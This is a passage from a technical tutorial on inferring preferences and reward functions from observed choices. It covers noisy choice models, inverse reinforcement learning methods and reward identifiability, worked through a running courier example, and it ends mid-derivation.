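Inferring strength of preference from choice frequencies also assumes that the frequencies come from one noisy agent. If 88 of 100 couriers always take A and the other 12 always take C, A is still chosen 88 per cent of the time, but that figure reflects how many couriers prefer A, not how strongly they prefer it. The same ambiguity affects reward models, since a 73 per cent vote for a response could reflect a mild preference shared by all annotators or a firm disagreement between two groups.

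### What β can and cannot tell

Only the product βu appears in the formula, so doubling every utility and halving β leaves all the probabilities the same. We therefore cannot tell from the data whether a courier cares twice as much about everything or makes choices that are half as noisy. The courier's β has a definite value only because we measure the score in minutes. In hours it would be 6. Econometricians usually fix the size of the noise instead, as *Multiple Choice* describes, and do not interpret the absolute size of the utilities. Rescaling the utilities does not change the trade-off w, because w is a ratio. But an observer who guesses β incorrectly instead of estimating it will get w wrong too. At β = 0.2, for example, the same 88 per cent would imply w = 30.

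If the courier never errs, the record gives no finite estimate of β. Suppose the courier took B over A on all 100 days. Then β = 0.5 explains the record better than β = 0.1, β = 1 explains it better still, and the fit keeps improving as β grows. If A also beat C every time, the observer again knows only that w is above 20. Statisticians can get a finite estimate by starting from a prior belief about plausible values of β, but the estimate then depends heavily on that prior.

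### Red buses and blue buses

Under Luce's axiom, the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on which other options are available. This property, independence of irrelevant alternatives, leads to wrong predictions when some options are near-copies of each other. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to drive or to take a red bus, and the bus company adds a blue bus that is identical except for its color. The commuter should still drive half the time and split the rest between the buses. But the formula keeps the odds of car against red bus at one to one, so it predicts that the commuter will choose each option a third of the time.

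The courier's observer could make the same error by drawing the map differently. If the map shows the two sides of the street on route B as separate routes, the formula predicts that the courier will take A on 16 per cent of days instead of 27. The error is worse when the observer works backwards from the courier's choices. If the courier still takes B, on one side or the other, 73 per cent of the time, the observer attributes part of this to B being counted as two options, and estimates β at 0.03 instead of 0.1. Since the courier chooses A over C 88 per cent of the time, the observer then infers that w is about 85, more than double the right answer.

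Adding copies of options doesn't change the chance of choosing each kind of option if every option has the same number of copies. Yellott imagines someone offered coffee, tea or milk, and then the same number of identical cups of each. The chance of choosing coffee should stay the same, and under the formula it does. He proved that among models with independent noise, this always holds only when the noise is Gumbel.

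Changing the shape of the noise does not solve the red bus problem. McFadden's example is a choice among a pony and two bicycles that differ only in colour. People might split evenly between the pony and either bicycle when offered just those two, but choose the pony half the time and each bicycle a quarter of the time when offered all three. A model that gives each option one average value and ignores how similar the options are cannot produce both results.

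### When more risk aversion predicts more gambling

The economists Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester showed in 2018 that adding noise to utility can also confuse the measurement of attitudes to risk. Consider a choice between $4 for certain and a gamble with equal chances of $2 and $10. Economists often use the utility function u(x) = x^(1−r) / (1−r) for money, where a higher r means more aversion to risk (at r = 1 the function is ln x). With β = 40, the formula gives:

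| r | Utility of the sure $4 minus average utility of the gamble | Predicted share taking the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.112 | 99% |
| 2 | 0.050 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.034 | 21% |
| 4 | 0.016 | 35% |

Anyone with an r of 2, 3 or 4 prefers the sure $4, so an optimal chooser would always take it. Yet once r reaches 2, the model predicts more gambling as risk aversion rises. This is because a higher r shrinks the utility differences between these amounts of money while β stays the same, so noise affects the choice more. An observer who sees people take the gamble 21 per cent of the time could conclude that r is 3 or about 1.6, since both values fit the data equally well.

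### Repairs and what they cost

The nested logit model is the simplest way to handle near-copies. It puts similar options into groups and lets the options in a group share some of their noise. A number λ between 0 and 1 sets how separate the options in a group are. For a car and two buses of equal utility, the probability of driving is 1/(1 + 2^λ), which is a third at λ = 1, as in the ordinary formula, and approaches a half as λ approaches 0. Hensher and Greene note that the model is relatively easy to estimate because its probabilities still have an explicit formula. However, the observer must decide on the groups.

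That is difficult for a robot watching human movements, because any path has countless slight variations. In 2020, Andreea Bobu and colleagues proposed dividing the weight of each path by a measure of how many similar paths there are. If the two sides of the street on route B count as identical, each gets half the weight, and the courier again takes B 73 per cent of the time. But the observer has to choose a measure of similarity that matches what the agent regards as similar.

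Another fix is to let the noise terms be correlated in any pattern. *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice* (Wise and Hausman, 1978) does this with normally distributed noise, so whatever raises the value of one bus on a given day can also raise the value of the other. This probit model has no simple formula for the probabilities, and in 1976 McFadden considered it impractical for more than four options. Computer simulation has since made it feasible, but it is still slow, and the correlations must also be estimated.

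Random-parameter models make the agent's tastes random. The courier's w might be 60 on a calm day and 20 in a rush. As the taste for bicycles varies, all bicycles rise and fall in value together, which removes most of the red bus problem. Apesteguia and Ballester recommend the same approach for risk. If r varies, the agent takes the gamble whenever r falls below a threshold, so shifting the whole distribution of r upwards can only reduce gambling. However, the observer has to assume a shape for the distribution of tastes, and a model with no other noise cannot explain mistakes. Every value of r ranks $4 above $2, so a single choice of $2 over $4 would refute such a model. The mixed logit model, which the *NLOGIT student manual* credits to McFadden and Kenneth Train, avoids this problem by combining random tastes with Gumbel noise, but it too requires simulation.

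### Do people infer preferences this way?

Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, tested whether a Boltzmann-rational model run in reverse matches how people guess what others like from what they choose. The model starts from a prior belief about how much someone likes each item, then uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to utilities that make the observed choice more probable. In their simplest example, each candy has utility 1 with probability 0.6 and 2 with probability 0.4, so the expected utility of candy X is 1.40. It rises to 1.51 after someone picks X over one other candy, and to 1.56 after they pick it over two. It stays at 1.40 if every bag on offer contains X.

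In the first experiment, 43 students received cards showing 47 choices between bags of candy. They ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested a liking for X. For both the students and the model, the strongest evidence was taking X alone over a bag of four other candies. Taking a bag of four that included X over a single other candy was weak evidence, since almost anyone would do that. The rank correlation between the model and the average student was 0.98, although the researchers had not fitted the model to the students' answers. A rival model that scored choices on up to ten surface features, such as the number of candies turned down, averaged a correlation of only 0.77 on choices not used to fit it.

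The second experiment used a puzzle from a 1974 study. One person chooses candy X over two other single candies. Another chooses a bag containing X and A over two other bags of two candies each. The second person gave up more candy, which suggests a stronger liking for X, but may have chosen the bag for A. Older theories could not weigh these considerations against each other. Under the model, the first person probably likes X more, and participants agreed.

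The third experiment is the most direct test of the optimality model against a noisy one. The researchers showed 30 people eight pairs of choices that would be equally informative if choosers always maximised utility. For example, someone who always takes the best option reveals nothing new by taking it again. In all eight pairs, participants on average saw stronger evidence in the choice that is more informative under the noisy model, so they did not expect others to be perfect maximisers.

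These results support the general idea of reversing a noisy choice model more than they support the Boltzmann formula. The correlation in the candy task was 0.97 with normal noise in place of Gumbel noise, and 0.96 with probabilities proportional to utility. The experiments also don't show that the inferences are accurate, because the choosers were invented and had no real tastes to compare the inferences with. *The Child as Econometrician* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) provides similar evidence for children, whose inferences about preferences matched a simple econometric model.

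The model matched students' judgments less closely when the items were unpleasant. In the first experiment, another 42 students judged choices between sets of electric shocks instead of candies, and ranked them by how well the chooser seemed to tolerate shock X. The correlation with the model fell to 0.90, and a single surface feature predicted the rankings of 21 of the 39 students in the analysis better than the model did. Some of the variation may come from how students interpreted the question. *Evaluating the inverse decision-making approach to preference learning*, an earlier analysis by Jern, Lucas and Kemp, found that one group of students seemed to judge how bearable X was in itself, while another judged whether it was more bearable than the other shocks. Choosing four shocks including X over a single different shock is strong evidence that X is bearable, but almost no evidence that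 it is more bearable than the others.

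## Behaviour over time: recovering a reward function

In the examples so far, the agent chose among complete options, such as a bag of candy or a whole route. When behaviour unfolds over many steps, an action matters mostly for where it leads. A courier who dislikes tunnels may still turn towards one because it comes out near the depot. The turn is therefore weak evidence of whether the courier likes tunnels. It shows only that the courier prefers the future that starts with the tunnel to the one that starts with the bridge.

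### Actions as choices between futures

The Q-value of an action measures how good that future is:

Q(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here R(s) is the reward for being in state s, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and V(s′) is the expected discounted reward from s′ onwards. Q* and V* are Q and V for an agent that acts optimally from the next step on. With γ = 0.9, a reward of −1 now and 10 two steps later is worth −1 + 8.1 = 7.1, so an optimal agent prefers it to a single reward of 7 now.

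Treating each whole policy as one option and applying the methods for single choices would reveal very little. An agent with two actions in each of ten states has 1,024 policies that never randomise, all on the same menu. Even a complete record of its behaviour would show only one choice from that menu, and not how the agent ranks the other 1,023 policies. IRL can infer more because it assumes that a single reward function explains the behaviour in every state, so ten numbers, one for each state, fix the values of all 1,024 policies. However, the observer has to know or estimate the transition probabilities and γ, and usually has to assume that the agent knows them too.

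### Ng and Russell's condition

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterises all the rewards that make a given policy optimal. Let P* be the matrix of transition probabilities under the observed policy, with a row for each current state and a column for each next state. Let P_a be the matrix for an agent that takes action a everywhere, and write R and V as columns with one number per state. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives the condition from the fact that an optimal action has the highest Q-value in its state:

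- A state's value is its own reward plus the discounted value of what follows, so V = R + γP*V. Solving for V gives V = (I − γP*)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix.
- The policy is optimal exactly when no other action has a higher Q-value in any state, so R + γP*V ≥ R + γP_aV for every action a.
- R cancels, and dividing by γ leaves (P* − P_a)V ≥ 0. Substituting for V gives the condition:

(P* − P_a)(I − γP*)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

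Each row is one inequality, for one state, and like Afriat's inequalities they are all linear in the unknowns.

For a small example, let the courier spend each hour either at home (H) or at the depot (D), with two actions available in both places, "go to H" and "go to D". The courier moves from H to D and then stays there. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 in every future hour is worth 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, so

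V(H) = R(H) + 9R(D) and V(D) = 10R(D).

The observed action leads to D from both states and the other action leads to H, so both rows of the condition reduce to V(D) − V(H) ≥ 0. This simplifies to R(D) ≥ R(H), which is all we can infer about this courier's rewards by assuming optimal behaviour.

Setting every reward to zero always satisfies the condition, since both sides are then zero. Any behaviour is then optimal, just as a constant utility function fits every shopping record. The same is true of any reward that is equal in all states, and many less trivial rewards usually fit as well.

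Ng and Russell proposed choosing among them by margin. The margin in each state is the left-hand side of the condition for the closest rival action, which measures how much better the observed action is. Their method selects the reward, within fixed limits, that maximises the sum of the margins over all states minus a penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute rewards. They included the penalty because they considered simple rewards more plausible. On a large map, it tends to leave rewards in a few places and zeros elsewhere.

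In the two-state example the total margin is 2(R(D) − R(H)). If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the rule gives R(H) = −1 and R(D) = 1 for any λ below 2, and zero for both when λ is above 2. The courier's behaviour is the same in both cases, so the limits and the penalty determine the size of the rewards. These rules are a reasonable way to select one reward function, but they add no evidence about what the courier wants.

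### When the agent sometimes takes the worse action

Suppose the courier goes from H to D in only 90 per cent of cases. An optimal agent varies its choice only between equally good actions, so the optimality model now implies R(D) = R(H), even though the courier usually goes to D.

The Boltzmann-rational model handles the pattern better. One way to apply it over time is to make the probability of each action proportional to exp(βQ*(s, a)). From either state the courier can reach the same places next, so V*(D) − V*(H) is simply R(D) − R(H). The two Q-values at H therefore differ by 0.9(R(D) − R(H)), and the log odds of the courier's choice give

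0.9β(R(D) − R(H)) = ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.20, so β(R(D) − R(H)) ≈ 2.44.

As with single choices, the data determine only the product of β and the reward difference. The model also predicts that the courier stays at D 90 per cent of the time. If the courier never left D, the observer would have to change the model, for instance by adding a penalty for moving.

### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

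A single best estimate hides how uncertain the observer should be. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), instead calculate a probability for every possible reward function. The method has three parts:

1. Choose a prior over reward functions. A uniform prior treats all rewards within some limits alike. A Laplacian prior suits problems in which most states hardly matter, and a Beta prior suits problems with a few valuable goals.
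2. For each candidate reward, compute Q* and the probability of each observed action, proportional to exp(βQ*(s, a)). Multiply these probabilities over all observations. (They write α for β and describe it as confidence in the agent's ability to choose well.)
3. Multiply by the prior and rescale, following Bayes' rule, to get the posterior probabilities.

Suppose β = 1 and R(D) − R(H) is −1, 0 or 1, with equal prior probability. The courier then goes from H to D with probability 29, 50 or 71 per cent, respectively. After three such moves in a row, the probability that the difference is 1 rises from 33 to 71 per cent. The probability that it is 0 is 25 per cent, and the probability that it is −1, meaning the courier prefers H, is just under 5 per cent.

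Realistic problems have too many reward functions to list, so the PolicyWalk algorithm draws samples from the posterior. It places reward functions on a grid and keeps track of the best policy for its current position. At each step it proposes a neighbouring reward function and checks whether the same policy is still optimal. If not, it can usually find the new optimal policy in a few rounds of recalculation. It then accepts the move with a probability that depends on how the posterior probabilities of the two reward functions compare. Over many steps, it visits reward functions in proportion to their posterior probability. Ramachandran and Amir treat the sum that makes the action probabilities add up to 1 as a constant that cancels in this comparison. But that sum changes with the reward function, so an exact sampler has to include it.

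An observer who must act on the results can use the reward function averaged over the posterior. For any fixed policy, value is linear in the reward, so the policy that is best for the average reward also has the highest expected value under the posterior. This suits dispatch software, which needs one policy even when the courier's motives are unclear.

In Bayesian terms, Ng and Russell's penalty amounts to a Laplacian prior over rewards. When the observer knows the agent's full policy and that policy is optimal, their algorithm returns the reward with the highest posterior probability under this prior. That reward can be unrepresentative, because the posterior often has several separate peaks.

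Ramachandran and Amir tested the method on random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states, using two kinds of imperfect agent. One had stopped learning before it reached the optimal policy, and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian estimates were closer to the true rewards than those of Ng and Russell's algorithm, and led to better policies. However, the method has to solve for optimal behaviour repeatedly. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) notes that researchers had demonstrated it only in fairly simple environments.

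### Maximum causal entropy

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) introduced a more scalable approach. Ziebart later extended it to environments with random transitions, and Gleave and Toyer derive this extended version.

The reward for a step is θ·φ(s, a), where φ lists measurable features of the step, such as minutes and injury risk, and θ gives each feature a weight. An agent's feature counts are the expected discounted totals of these features over a trip. Two policies with the same feature counts earn the same expected reward whatever the weights are. If dispatch software sends riders on trips with the same average minutes and injury risk as the courier's, it does as well as the courier under the courier's own weights, even if nobody knows those weights.

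Many policies can match the courier's feature counts. The method picks the most random of them, measured by causal entropy, which adds up the expected entropy of the agent's choice at each step, given the state at that step. As in the maximum-entropy derivation for single choices, each constraint gets a multiplier, and these multipliers turn out to be the reward weights θ. The resulting policy satisfies

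Q(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = ln Σ exp(Q(s, a))

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)),

where the sum in the second line runs over the actions available in s. The first two lines form the soft Bellman equation. The ordinary Bellman equation has the largest Q-value in place of the second line. The soft version is always at least that large, and exceeds it by at most the logarithm of the number of actions. The weights θ absorb β, so doubling all of them makes the choices sharper.

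To fit the weights, the observer repeats four steps:

1. Start from a guess for θ.
2. Solve the soft Bellman equation, working backwards from the last step, or repeating the calculation until the values settle if there is no last step.
3. Follow the resulting policy forwards to predict the feature counts.
4. Change θ by a small multiple of the observed counts minus the predicted counts, and go back to step 2.

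In the four-route example, each route is a complete trip. With the courier's true values of w = 40 and β = 0.1, trips average 32.2 minutes and cause 1.04 injuries per 10,000 trips. Suppose the observer starts from w = 20, with weights of −0.1 per minute and −2 per injury. With these weights, the predicted averages are 28.6 minutes and 1.34 injuries. The observed averages differ from these by +3.65 minutes and −0.30 injuries, so the next guess penalises minutes less and injuries slightly more. A step of 0.01 times the differences gives weights of −0.063 and −2.003, which raises w to about 32. The observer repeats this until the predicted averages match the observed ones.

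Gleave and Toyer also show that the weights that match the feature counts are the ones that make the observed behaviour most probable under the model. Maximising this probability still makes sense when a neural network replaces the weighted sum of features, and researchers have used this approach to learn rewards from images and for simulated robots.

### Why the entropy has to be causal

When the result of each action is certain and the starting point is fixed, the probability of a whole trip under the model is proportional to exp(total discounted reward of the trip). When results are uncertain, using the same formula multiplied by the probability of each random event makes the model predict reckless behaviour.

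Suppose a shortcut leads to a total reward of 10 or −10 with equal probability, and a safe road is worth 4 for certain. The trip formula gives the shortcut a weight of ½e¹⁰ + ½e⁻¹⁰, or about 11,000, against e⁴, or about 55, for the safe road. It therefore predicts that the agent takes the shortcut 99.5 per cent of the time, as if the agent could choose to be lucky. The causal version averages over luck before it compares actions, so the shortcut has a value of 0 and the safe road 4. It predicts that the agent takes the shortcut only 1.8 per cent of the time.

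### Two kinds of noisy planner

Bayesian IRL and maximum causal entropy IRL both use exponentials of Q-values, but they differ in how they treat later steps. Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian model uses Q*, so the agent may err now but evaluates each action as if it will choose perfectly from the next step on. The maximum-entropy policy uses soft values throughout, which are higher for states that offer more choice, other things being equal.

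In the two-state example both models give 2.44, because the courier has the same two actions in each state. The results differ if the move to D is permanent:

| Probability of leaving H | R(D) − R(H) from softmax over Q* (β = 1) | R(D) − R(H) from the maximum-entropy policy |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.44 | 2.55 |
| 60% | 0.45 | 0.96 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.69 |

A courier who stays at H can choose again the next hour, and this freedom adds to the soft value of staying. If the courier still leaves half the time, D must be better than H under the maximum-entropy model, whereas under the other model the courier is indifferent between them.

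The models also differ in how they treat similar paths. Suppose the bridge leads to one street and the tunnel to a choice of two, all three complete trips are equally good, and there is no discounting. Softmax over Q* predicts that the agent takes the tunnel half the time. The maximum-entropy policy gives each trip a probability of one third, so it predicts the tunnel two-thirds of the time. The maximum-entropy prediction is sensible if the two streets are different, but if they are nearly identical, it repeats the red bus mistake.

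On real driving data, the two noise models performed similarly, and both did clearly better than assuming that drivers care only about time. In a comparison reproduced in a University of Toronto lecture, the maximum-entropy model's routes matched 78.8 per cent of what drivers did, and the softmax model's matched 77.3 per cent. Minimising expected travel time matched 72.4 per cent.

### Bus engines and the same equation

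Economists derived the soft Bellman equation in a different way. In 1987, Rust studied how Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for a city bus company, decided when to replace engines. The state was an engine's mileage since its last replacement, and each month Zurcher chose whether to keep or replace the engine. A new engine costs a lot now but lowers the risk of breakdowns later, so a single month's costs cannot explain the decision. Economists call such models dynamic discrete choice models.

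Rust's model adds to each reward r(s, a) a random shock ε(a) that the observer never sees, like the noise in Thurstone's model of single choices. The agent knows the current shocks (Zurcher might know that a mechanic is off sick) but not the future ones. If the shocks are independent Gumbel noise with mean zero and standard scale, the expected value of the best action is ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)), which is the second line of the soft Bellman equation.

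Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two models are equivalent, so the same reward and discount factor lead to the same behaviour. This is because shocks and entropy add the same amount to value. When the agent takes an action that it chooses with probability p, that action's shock averages −ln p. An action that the agent takes 10 per cent of the time needs a large shock in its favour, 2.30 on average, while one that it takes 90 per cent of the time needs only 0.11. Weighting these by how often the agent takes each action gives an average of 0.33, which is the entropy of a 90:10 choice.

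As with single choices, an observer cannot tell from behaviour whether an agent likes to vary its actions or responds to reasons the observer cannot see. Rawat and Rust doubt that people like to vary their actions, since it is unclear why anyone would care about the entropy of their own policy.

### Estimating a reward without repeated planning

Rust's original estimator, the nested fixed-point algorithm, solves the soft Bellman equation again for every guess at the reward. Maximum causal entropy IRL requires the same repeated computation. Rawat and Rust note that the number of operations in each round of the standard solution method grows with the square of the number of states. If continuous quantities describe the state, the number of states grows exponentially with the number of quantities.

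In 1993, Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found a way to avoid most of this work. They first estimated how often the agent takes each action in each state, then used those frequencies to work out the values. In the soft model, V(s) = Q(s, a) − ln π(a | s) for every action, so the observed probabilities contain information about the future the agent expects.

For the courier who can move both ways, the log odds at H are 2.20. They must equal 0.9(V(D) − V(H)), so V(D) − V(H) = 2.44. The courier chooses "go to D" with the same probability in both states, and the action leads to the same place, so the values differ only because the current rewards differ. R(D) − R(H) is therefore also 2.44, and the observer has found it without solving for the courier's plan.

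*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) extends this idea with machine learning. First, a classifier learns to predict the agent's action from the state. The logarithm of its predicted probability, ln π(a | s), is a reward that fits the behaviour perfectly. The exponentials of this reward sum to 1 in every state, so V is zero everywhere and the softmax returns the observed probabilities. For the courier, this reward is −0.11 for going to D and −2.30 for going to H.

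That reward merely restates the behaviour, so the observer must next assume some fact about rewards, called a normalisation. Economists often assume that doing nothing earns zero. A series of ordinary regressions then finds the one reward that fits both the behaviour and the assumption. If staying put earns zero in both places, the courier gets about +22 for moving from H to D and −22 for moving back. The 22 is the value of an extra 2.44 in every future hour. The state rewards and these moving rewards predict the same behaviour, so only outside knowledge can favour one over the other. The choice does not affect comparisons between policies in the same environment, but it can matter when the transition probabilities change.

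In simulations with known rewards, the method was more accurate than DeepPQR, an earlier two-step method. With 200 trajectories and few examples of the do-nothing action, its mean squared error was 0.91, against 2.60 for DeepPQR. With 2,500 trajectories and more such examples, the errors were closer, at 0.60 and 0.70. DeepPQR learns part of its estimate only from cases in which the agent did nothing, while the newer method can learn from every case.

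### How fast the estimates improve

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied how much data maximum-entropy methods need when the reward is a weighted sum of features. They proved that the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observed trajectories. The same holds for the extra error in predicting behaviour, beyond what the best available weights would give. Earlier guarantees for IRL mostly had errors shrinking like 1/√n. Four times as much data thus cuts these errors to a quarter instead of a half. (The error in the weights before squaring still only halves.)

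The result measures error more strictly in directions that the data can reveal, so it doesn't guarantee that every weight can be recovered. It also holds when no reward in the chosen class explains the agent's behaviour, but the estimates then approach the best-fitting weights, which may not describe what the agent wants.

Their paper also shows that matching feature counts and maximising probability agree with unlimited data, but with limited data they agree in general only if the result of every action is certain. Otherwise, chance events in the sample can make the two methods give different answers. Matching feature counts then has a practical advantage because the problem stays convex, meaning that an algorithm cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. Maximising probability can lose this property.

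### Learning from several imperfect demonstrators

An observer can also allow for imperfect behaviour without a noise model. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses inequalities like Ng and Russell's, but lets each demonstrator fall short of the optimum by up to a stated amount, ε. The observer keeps the rewards that are consistent with every demonstrator's behaviour, given that allowance.

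Even a poor demonstrator can be informative. Suppose a second courier starts at H and never leaves. This courier's discounted average reward is R(H) per hour, while leaving at once would earn 0.1R(H) + 0.9R(D). If the observer knows that the courier falls short of optimal by at most 0.09 per hour, then R(D) can exceed R(H) by at most 0.1. The first courier's behaviour was optimal, which implies that R(D) is at least R(H), so the two couriers together confine R(D) − R(H) to between 0 and 0.1.

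Adding demonstrators can shrink the set of possible rewards but never enlarge it. Kim and colleagues prove that, if the demonstrators' behaviour is varied enough, this set can approach the one an optimal demonstrator would give, even when every demonstrator is far from optimal. They also construct cases in which maximum-entropy and ranking methods keep a fixed error while their own method's error can be made arbitrarily small. Methods that maximise probability tend to assign high rewards to whatever demonstrators do often, including their common mistakes.

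The method's weak point is that someone has to supply ε. If ε is too small, the method can rule out the true reward, and if it is too large, the method rules out very little. A reward function that values everything equally also remains in the set, as in the couriers' range of 0 to 0.1, so the method still needs a rule for choosing among the remaining functions. The noise models do not need ε, but they rely on the demonstrators' errors having an assumed form, which systematic biases do not have.

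### Routes for Google Maps

Road networks test whether these methods work at scale. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) describes recursive logit, transport researchers' version of the soft Bellman equation. It predicts a trip one road link at a time, so it doesn't need to list all possible routes. But it must solve a separate planning problem for each destination, and a world map has hundreds of millions of states.

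*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes how Google's researchers made the calculation manageable. They compressed the road graph, split the work by region and started the calculations from better initial values. They also introduced Receding Horizon Inverse Planning, an algorithm that uses a slow random policy for the first part of a trip and a fast best-path planner for the rest. If the first part is a single step, the agent chooses by softmax over optimal Q-values, as in Bayesian IRL. If it covers the whole trip, the agent follows the maximum-entropy policy. Engineers can move between these two noisy planners by adjusting the length of the first part, which lets them tune for speed and accuracy.

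The final policy produced the 16 to 24 per cent improvement in route quality. Rawat and Rust report that the reward function had 360 million parameters, more than three for each of the 110 million trips, whereas the courier's involved a single trade-off between minutes and injuries.

The improvement is good evidence that inferred rewards can help recommend routes, but weaker evidence that the parameters describe what travellers care about. Tran and colleagues warn that a flexible reward can reflect factors other than preferences, such as congestion, errors in location data or unavailable roads. For example, a reward that treats a long-standing street closure as a dislike of that street will predict trips well during the closure, but will keep sending people around the street after it reopens.

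## What behaviour leaves undetermined

Suppose an observer watches an agent forever and assumes the right behavioural model. The observer can then find the agent's exact policy by counting how often it takes each action in each state, and the transition probabilities by counting where each action leads. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) starts from this ideal case and examines what the observer still cannot know about the reward.

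The courier who goes from home (H) to the depot (D) 90 per cent of the time, and then stays there 90 per cent of the time, shows that a good deal remains open. With γ = 0.9 and β = 1, the three rewards already worked out for this courier all predict exactly this behaviour:

- The state reward is 2.44 for each hour at D and zero for each hour at H.
- The moving reward is 22 for going from H to D, −22 for going back and zero for staying put.
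- The habit reward is −0.11 for choosing D and −2.30 for choosing H, which are the logarithms of the courier's choice probabilities.

More data of the same kind cannot help, because the three rewards agree about all of it.

### Three changes that leave the policy order alone

Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number. This multiplies every policy's value by that number too, so the ranking of policies stays the same and an optimal agent behaves as before. If the agent is Boltzmann-rational, only an observer who knows β can detect the change, as with single choices.

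Potential shaping moves reward between earlier and later steps. Suppose the courier can ride straight to the depot or go through a tunnel and arrive one step later. Adding 9 to the reward for entering the tunnel and subtracting 10 from the reward for leaving it doesn't affect which route the courier chooses. With γ = 0.9, the courier at the entrance values the later loss of 10 at 9, so the two changes cancel. Once inside the tunnel, the courier will lose the 10 whatever happens, so the loss doesn't affect any choice there either.

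In general, we can pick any number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and change the reward to

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In the tunnel example, Φ is 10 for the tunnel and zero elsewhere. Over a whole trip through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the added terms are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

Every potential except the first is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. All trips from the same starting point therefore gain or lose the same amount. The Q-values of all actions in a state also shift by the same amount, −Φ(s), so the odds between the actions don't change. Skalse and Abate prove that the same is true of the soft Q-values in the maximum-entropy model.

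The courier's three rewards differ in this way. Shaping the state reward with Φ(H) = 0 and Φ(D) = 24.4 gives the moving reward. Using each state's soft value V as Φ instead gives the habit reward, because R + γV(s′) − V(s) is the logarithm of the choice probability. Adding the same constant to every reward is also shaping, with an equal potential in every state.

Successor-state redistribution applies when the result of an action is uncertain. Suppose the bridge leads to the far bank nine times in ten and to a closed barrier one time in ten. A reward of −5 in both cases has the same average as a reward of 0 for reaching the far bank and −50 for meeting the barrier. The courier must choose before knowing the result, so only the average matters. Redistribution can also set any reward for a result that never happens, such as the bridge leading straight to the courier's home.

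Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies identically in a given environment exactly when we can turn one into the other by some combination of scaling, shaping and redistribution.

### What each behavioural model reveals

For a Boltzmann-rational agent with known β, the policy determines the reward up to shaping and redistribution. Skalse and Abate prove this for softmax over optimal Q-values and for the maximum-causal-entropy policy. Since neither change affects the policy order, the observer learns how the agent ranks every policy in that environment, including policies it would hardly ever follow. If β is unknown, the reward's scale is also undetermined, but rescaling preserves the order too.

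A noisy agent reveals this much because it takes every action some of the time. The log odds between two actions give the difference between their Q-values, even when both actions are poor. They don't show how good the state is, because that affects all its actions equally. Cao and colleagues make the same point by counting. With n states and k actions, a reward that depends on the state and action has nk unknowns. The probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent facts, which leaves n numbers free, one for each state. The courier's reward has four unknowns and the policy supplies two facts, so two numbers remain free.

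These free numbers are the values of the states. For any value function v that we care to write down, Cao and colleagues show that exactly one reward produces both v and the observed policy:

R(s, a) = (1/β) ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′).

Setting the value function v to zero everywhere gives the habit reward. Behaviour alone therefore contains no information about the value function, and cannot show whether an agent likes tunnels themselves or the places they lead to.

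An optimal agent's choices show which action is best in each state, but not by how much, or how the other actions compare. If it always takes the first of three actions, for example, their rewards could be 3, 2 and 1, or 3, 1 and 2. Skalse and Abate prove that optimal behaviour determines only the set of optimal policies, and that in every type of environment but one, two reward functions can have the same optimal policies but rank the others differently. The exception is an environment with one state and two actions, where knowing the better action is enough to rank every policy by how often it takes that action.

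The observer cannot be certain of even the set of optimal policies unless the agent takes each optimal action some of the time. If two routes are equally good and the courier always takes the same one, the observer cannot tell that the other is just as good.

How the agent ranks the other policies matters whenever nobody can carry out the best one. For example, dispatch software that has to choose between two imperfect plans needs a ranking of the two, which perfect behaviour doesn't provide.

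Parts of these results are much older than the theorems above. As Cao and colleagues recount, Rudolf Kalman asked in 1964 whether one could recover a controller's cost function from its optimal behaviour. Kang credits the classical identification result in econometrics to Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar, who published it in 2002. Cao and colleagues proved their version for maximum-entropy agents in 2021. Skalse and Abate added the model based on optimal Q-values and let the reward depend on the next state, which added redistribution to the analysis. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour have since extended the shaping result to continuous states and actions, such as positions and steering angles.

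### When the discount factor changes

The ambiguity is harmless if the observer uses the reward in the environment where the agent produced the behaviour. But people usually want a reward so they can predict or produce behaviour in a new environment. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that patterns estimated under one government policy will shift when the policy changes, because people adapt their decisions to the policy. Cao and colleagues give this argument as a reason for wanting the agent's actual reward and not just one that fits the observed behaviour.

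Suppose the observer's reward R₂ differs from the true reward R₁ by shaping at the discount factor γ₁, and someone then uses R₂ with a discount factor of γ₂. We can split R₂ into two parts:

R₂ = [R₁ + γ₂Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′).

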